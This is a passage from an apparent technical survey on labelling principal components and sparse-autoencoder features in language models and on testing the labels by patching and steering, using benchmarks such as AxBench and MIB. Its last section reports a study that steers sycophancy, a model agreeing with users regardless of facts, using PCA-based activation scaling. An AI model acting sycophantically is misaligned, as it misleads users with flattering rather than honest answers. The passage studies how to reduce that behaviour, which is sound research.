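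The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1% of images contain a concept, a rater with that error rate will wrongly mark about 15 images as containing it for each one marked correctly. Even when two independent raters both say the concept is present, it is there only 31% of the time. The study therefore combined the ratings with an image-text model's prior estimate for each image. This combination accounts for the rest of the saving.

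Two of the five labelling methods compared, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, used general-purpose language models and had average correlations of 0.125 and 0.120. Linear Explanations, which picks concepts from a fixed list, scored highest at 0.195. It used the same image-text model that supplied the priors, but it also scored highest with priors that did not depend on that model. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did better because it fits the whole range of activations, whereas the language models worked mainly from the most strongly activating examples and produced labels that were too specific. The language models' labels also varied more in quality from neuron to neuron.

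The study doesn't rank the best current explainers. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, and Describe-and-Dissect ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finding about the middle of the range probably applies even more strongly to principal components.

Human evaluation is rarer in research on language-model internals. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to the cost and ambiguity of deciding what a polysemantic unit does, and to a tradition of writing explanations for experts. Rating passages is also slower than rating pictures. A workable compromise may be to estimate the automated judge's error rate by having people check a random sample of its decisions.

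### When explainers disagree

On Neuronpedia, neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has two labels. GPT-4 Turbo described it as "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described it as mentions of a specific NBA player, including statistics and descriptions of play, along with repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. Both models used OpenAI's format, which pairs tokens with activations.

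The labels overlap a little, since a player's name is a personal name, but the first implies that the neuron activates on "London", while the second implies that it activates on a row of zeros and not on "London". Neither label has a score on the site, so there is no basis for assuming that the newer model is right. GPT-5 may have noticed details that GPT-4 Turbo left out, or it may have described the few passages it saw too literally. A dozen test sentences with place names, other athletes and rows of digits would help a lot in deciding between the labels.

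It is hard to tell whether stronger explainers have helped in general, because most studies change several things at once. The best evidence of progress comes from Tigges and colleagues (2026), but their explainers were agents that ran experiments on each neuron, so the gain may come as much from testing hypotheses as from a better model. Evidence about other agents is more limited. The evaluation of *SAGE* (2025), an agentic explainer for SAE features, sampled only ten features in each layer it covered.

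A better simulator can also raise scores without any improvement in the labels. When the commercial model in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* simulated the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from GPT-4's unchanged labels, the average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197. About 0.027 of that increase came from telling active excerpts apart from inactive ones, and only 0.010 from predicting tokens within an excerpt.

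Newer explainers can find patterns that older ones missed, as in Cammarata's example of the neuron for "pr". There is less evidence that a stronger model, given the same passages and one attempt, reliably writes a more accurate label. Which passages the model gets and whether it can test its guesses seem to matter at least as much as its strength.

### Checks for a labelled component

Delisle and Tan used a protocol for SAE features that addresses several of these problems and could easily be adapted to components. The explainer and the tests used separate sets of articles. For each feature, the explainer received up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The test included up to 50 passages in which the feature was inactive but a similar one was active, which are much harder to reject than random text. Two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct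 and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, each wrote labels and tested the other's.

A labelled principal component should pass the following checks:

- **New text.** Score the label on documents that neither PCA nor the explainer has used, sampled uniformly, and repeat with several draws. Then write sentences that fit the label, along with near misses such as opposites and the same words in a different grammatical role. The component should respond to the first group and much less to the second. Shuffled labels give the baseline for the score.
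- **Both ends.** Write a separate label for each end. Text that fits the positive label should have high component scores and text that fits the negative label should have low ones, compared with ordinary text. If one end has no describable content, the label should say so.
- **The middle of the range.** Divide the component scores into bands and test the label in each. A label that only works in the extreme bands, like "court cases from the 1980s" for PC1 in the two-feature example, should carry that restriction.
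- **A random-direction control.** Give random directions the same passages, prompts and number of attempts. A direction drawn uniformly from a layer with 3,072 neurons has on average only 0.03% of the variance, so beating it may only show that high-variance directions are easier to describe. A stricter control takes random mixtures of the same leading components. If those get equally good labels, the particular axes that PCA chose add nothing to the subspace. Running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights tests whether training had anything to do with the result.
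- **A second explainer.** Have a model from another developer label the component from a different draw of passages. Compare what the two labels predict on new text, since two labels can use similar words and make different predictions, or the reverse. Where the predictions conflict, test sentences can show which label is closer, or that both describe part of the component.

The number of components also limits how small a difference the test can detect. If label scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the averages of 30 components and 30 random directions has a standard error of about 0.05, so an advantage of less than about 0.1 could easily be chance. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 reliably would take about 250 components and as many random directions.

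## Interventions on labelled components

A label can pass every check in the previous section and still describe a component that the model never uses, because those checks only compare the label with the component's activity. The layer's output weights may cancel the component, as with the two neurons that share an output vector, or it may have no effect on later layers. The component may also be correlated with another direction that is the one affecting the model's output. Huang and colleagues distinguish between concepts that a model encodes and concepts that it uses.

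Researchers test whether a model uses a component by changing that component while the model runs and observing the output. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an SAE feature that is active on apostrophes, from the residual stream of a small Pythia model. When they removed the feature, the prediction for "s" fell most. This token follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". The intervention showed how the feature affects the model's predictions, whereas the label "apostrophes" only describes when it is active.

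### Three ways to change a component

Write s(a) = v·(a − μ) for the score of activation vector a on component v, and a′ for the edited vector.

- Removing the component: a′ = a − s(a)v
- Replacing its score with the one from another input: a′ = a + (s(a_source) − s(a))v
- Increasing it: a′ = a + αv

Removing a component sets its score to zero, which is the score's average over the corpus. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 in GPT-2 this way by substituting the overall average, and the loss rose. Researchers usually call replacing a component "activation patching" and increasing one "steering". In steering, the experimenter picks the strength α, and a negative α pushes towards the component's other end.

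These edits can do something quite different from what the label suggests. In the earlier example, the feature for legal text was f₁ = (1, 0), the feature for references to the 1980s was f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the positive end of PC2 had the label "legal text". Removing PC2 from a token of legal text turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.4), which is ½f₁ + ½f₂. The edit removes only half of the legal feature and adds a half-strength reference to the 1980s.

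One advantage of replacement is that the model produces the new score on some input, but the edited vector may still be unrealistic. Copying the PC2 score of a legal token into a token with neither feature gives ½f₁ − ½f₂, and no real token in the example has a negative amount of f₂.

If editing a component doesn't change the output, the model may still use that component, since other directions may carry the same information. A large change in the output may only mean that the edit damaged the activations. Comparison with edits of the same size along random directions helps to detect damage. Checking that the change in the output is consistent with the label also helps.

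### Swapping a name

Cunningham and colleagues compared principal components with SAE features by patching both in the residual stream of Pythia-410M. The task was to complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". For each sentence they made a variant with another name, such as "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They ran the model on the variant and saved its scores on every component or feature at every token. Then they ran it on the original sentence, patched in some of the saved scores at one layer, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those for the variant. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

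A search algorithm ordered the principal components, and separately the SAE features, by their effect on 50 examples, so that each new patch usually brought the predictions closer to the target. At layer 11 of 24, reaching a given divergence took more patches and larger edits with principal components than with SAE features. Cunningham and colleagues present these results as graphs without listing numbers. SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparse training.

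Components that mix features would explain the extra patches. In the two-feature example, one patch along f₁ turns a token with neither feature into legal text. Patching only PC1 gives ½f₁ + ½f₂, and removing the unwanted ½f₂ requires patching PC2 as well.

In this test, PCA is better than an SAE for replacing everything. Patching all 1,024 components at every token reproduces the variant's residual stream exactly, so the divergence must reach zero. An SAE always leaves some reconstruction error, and the SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty stopped further from the target. The SAE is still the better tool for finding a short list of directions that carry the name.

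The experiment used no labels; the algorithm chose directions by their effects. The result is therefore evidence about whether components are convenient units, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's labels would have led anyone to the right components.

### Choosing neurons by their labels

Huang and colleagues investigated that question for GPT-4's labels of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. They wrote prompts whose correct continuation depends on a concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then replacing their values on this prompt with their values on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

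They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, which together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL performed without errors, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. They patched between 1% and 100% of the neurons at a time, chosen in one of three ways:

- by GPT-4's confidence that the concept explained the neuron
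- at random
- by how strongly the neuron responded to words for the concept and how weakly to other words in the test prompts

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. For numbers, however, choosing neurons by label worked better than choosing at random but far worse than choosing neurons by their response. Huang and colleagues point out that someone using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would usually do about as well picking them at random.

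The relevant neurons did exist, since in the first layer the 20% that responded most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. This comparison puts the labels at a slight disadvantage, because these neurons were selected by their responses to words from the test prompts. Still, it suggests that the labels caused much of the failure. The rest comes from using single neurons as units. Huang and colleagues found no task where patching one neuron changed the answer, and in the middle and later layers they had to patch several consecutive layers to see an effect.

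A component combines many neurons, so patching a component could have a larger effect than patching any of its neurons alone. To test this with the same design, one would patch the score of a component labelled "years" from the 2000 prompt into the 2023 prompt and check whether the model outputs 2001. Patching the whole layer gives a rough upper limit on the effect. If even that doesn't produce 2001, patching a single component is unlikely to, and its failure wouldn't be evidence against the label.

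### Steering with one component

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for making a model write about it. It used the residual stream at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses without it.

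For the PCA method, Wu and colleagues took the activations on the texts with the concept, subtracted their mean and kept PC1. To steer, they added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it answered everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. They tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best for each concept on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

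| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. PC1 did worse than most of the methods on both tasks. It beat the SAE feature on about 43% of concepts, counting ties as half.

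This result is expected, because PCA picks out the directions of greatest variance. Suppose a concept moves activations by 1 along one axis, while the genre of the text moves them along a perpendicular axis with variance 1. Among texts that all contain the concept, the concept axis has no variance, so PC1 is the genre axis. Adding an equal number of texts without the concept gives the concept axis a variance of only 0.25, so PC1 is still the genre axis. The difference in means between the two sets, however, points exactly along the concept axis. Wu and colleagues tried fitting PCA on both sets of texts and found no significant difference. The arbitrary sign of PC1 may also hurt, because adding the component could suppress the concept unless somebody checks which end goes with it.

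The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered no better than PC1. As the earlier example with overlapping features showed, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that produces it. Testing a label only against activity therefore gives no information about which direction produces the concept.

Poor labels may also partly explain the SAEs' low scores. Wu and colleagues note that the Neuronpedia labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised method and came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute and scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. Even when they used only the interpretability parts of their method, the chosen features were surprisingly good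 at causing what their labels described. This is more encouraging than Huang and colleagues' result, though it concerns SAE features and much more careful labelling.

### Letting a mask choose the components

PCA looks better in another benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well different methods locate a variable that a model might compute on the way to its answer. One such variable is the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. If the researchers patch only the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into the first sum, the model should answer 32. A method's score is the percentage of such patches that produce the expected answer.

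Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select which principal components to patch, using the expected answers as supervision. They trained masks the same way over SAE features and over the individual coordinates of the activation vector. They also included distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead trains the directions for each variable. All the results below are from the residual stream, averaged over layers.

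| Task and variable | Model | PCA | SAE | Plain coordinates | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, position of the answer | Gemma-2-2B | 64 | 54 | 63 | 76 |
| Science questions, position of the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 55 | 69 | 74 |
| Colour questions, answer letter | Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 73 | 84 | 95 |
| Colour questions, answer letter | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 80 | 86 | 94 |
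| Facts about cities, continent | Gemma-2-2B | 63 | 64 | 66 | 75 |
| Facts about cities, continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Addition, carried 1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 38 | 47 | 54 |

PCA beat SAEs by 8 to 17 points on science questions from the ARC dataset, trailed them by 1 to 3 points on facts about cities, and matched them on addition. Mueller and colleagues write that SAE features did worst of all the masked methods except on the colour questions, but SAEs scored slightly higher than PCA in their own averages for cities.

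PCA did badly on the colour questions, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to estimate good components. This is plausible, since one vector per question would give at most 99 components, far fewer than the residual stream has dimensions. PCA's score for the answer letter in Llama also suggests a problem, since it was 65, against 77 for patching the entire vector. A mask that selected every component would have matched 77 if the components had covered the whole space, so either they didn't cover it or the mask was poorly trained.

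AxBench and MIB can give different results for PCA because they test it differently. AxBench uses a single component, chosen by variance, while MIB allows any number of components, chosen by their effect on the answer. When PCA splits a concept between two components, as with legal text in the earlier example, neither component alone is enough, but patching both works exactly. Performance in MIB therefore depends on the subspace that the chosen components span, and PCA is better at finding subspaces than at finding single concepts.

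MIB and AxBench also differ in how they edit and test the model. MIB copies in scores from a real input and checks a short answer, while AxBench adds a fixed vector and requires fluent output for up to 128 tokens.

Much of PCA's success in MIB may be due to the trained mask. Masks given the same kind of training on the plain coordinates did better than masks on the principal components in 16 of the 18 averages that Mueller and colleagues report as percentages. PCA's rotation of the space usually made the variables slightly harder to isolate.

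Later work on the same benchmark suggests that using one fixed set of linear directions is a limitation. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used nonlinear functions during training located variables substantially better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry, with separate directions for different regions of the space. On the colour questions, this approach beat SAEs by up to 15 points and also beat PCA in Gemma.

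### When the experimenter chooses the concept

The text used to fit PCA affects what an intervention can show about labels. Cunningham and colleagues used general text and didn't decide in advance what any component should be about, so a label for one of these components is a guess that an intervention could refute. In AxBench and MIB, the researchers chose a concept or variable first and fitted PCA on text selected to bring it out. If steering then works, it shows that the chosen contrast has a usable direction or subspace, but not that ChatGPT could have found and named that direction among the components of general text.

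Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) took this approach furthest in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. To study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, they built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. In each prompt, the user states a preference and the text ends with "Answer: (A)". Option A is the user's preferred answer in one version and the answer the model would choose without hearing an opinion in the other. The two prompts in a pair therefore differ both in whether option A matches the user's preference and in whether it matches the model's default answer.

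Chen and colleagues recorded the residual stream late in each prompt, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. They subtracted one activation from the other within each pair, centred these differences and kept the top 100 components, or 150 for Gemma. To steer, they split the activation into the part p inside this subspace and the remainder r, and scaled the two parts differently:

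h′ = μ + β²p + βr

Here μ is the average difference between the paired activations, and p + r = h − μ. Setting β = 1 changes nothing, while β = 1.8 multiplies the part in the subspace by 3.24 and everything else by 1.8.

Across three models and three datasets, the best setting raised the rate of honest answers by 13.5 percentage points on average, and the worst lowered it by 18.0. Honesty rose fairly consistently with β (average rank correlation 0.92). Adding the difference in means also had sizeable effects, but its rank correlation was −0.12, so adding more of it didn't reliably increase honesty.

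It is less clear how much of this control is due to the components. Scaling r also changes the rest of the activation, and a larger residual stream reduces the relative influence of later layers, because their outputs stay roughly the same size. When Chen and colleagues kept only the subspace term, the rank correlation fell to −0.21, and at β = 1.8 Llama gave almost no valid answers on two datasets. With only the remainder term, the correlation was 0.18. The control came from combining the two terms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the subspace or of any one component.

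Because the differences are centred, the components describe how the pairs vary around their average difference, and much of that variation may be about the content of the questions. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, centring would leave only zeros and PCA would find no components, although the difference in means would identify the direction perfectly. The subspace does carry some information about the contrast, since the share of an activation's squared length inside it separated the two versions of the prompts with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.94. However, Chen and colleagues had chosen the layer and the number of components to maximise this AUC on the same 200 pairs.

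They then used the weights-only method described earlier to find which words each end of the top ten components promoted. The positive ends promoted words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". The negative ends promoted agreeing words, such as "indeed", "truly" and "sure", and code fragments, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", that have no apparent connection with sycophancy. Among the examples listed, the agreeing words come only from Qwen and the code fragments only from Gemma and Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as the sycophancy signal.

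Pooling the ten components makes even the sensible words hard to interpret. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the positive ends have no particular relation to one another, and a theme they all share could come from the choice of representative words. Comparing separate lists of the top tokens at each end of each component with the same lists for random directions would show whether "reasoning" and "indeed" appear more often than they would by chance.
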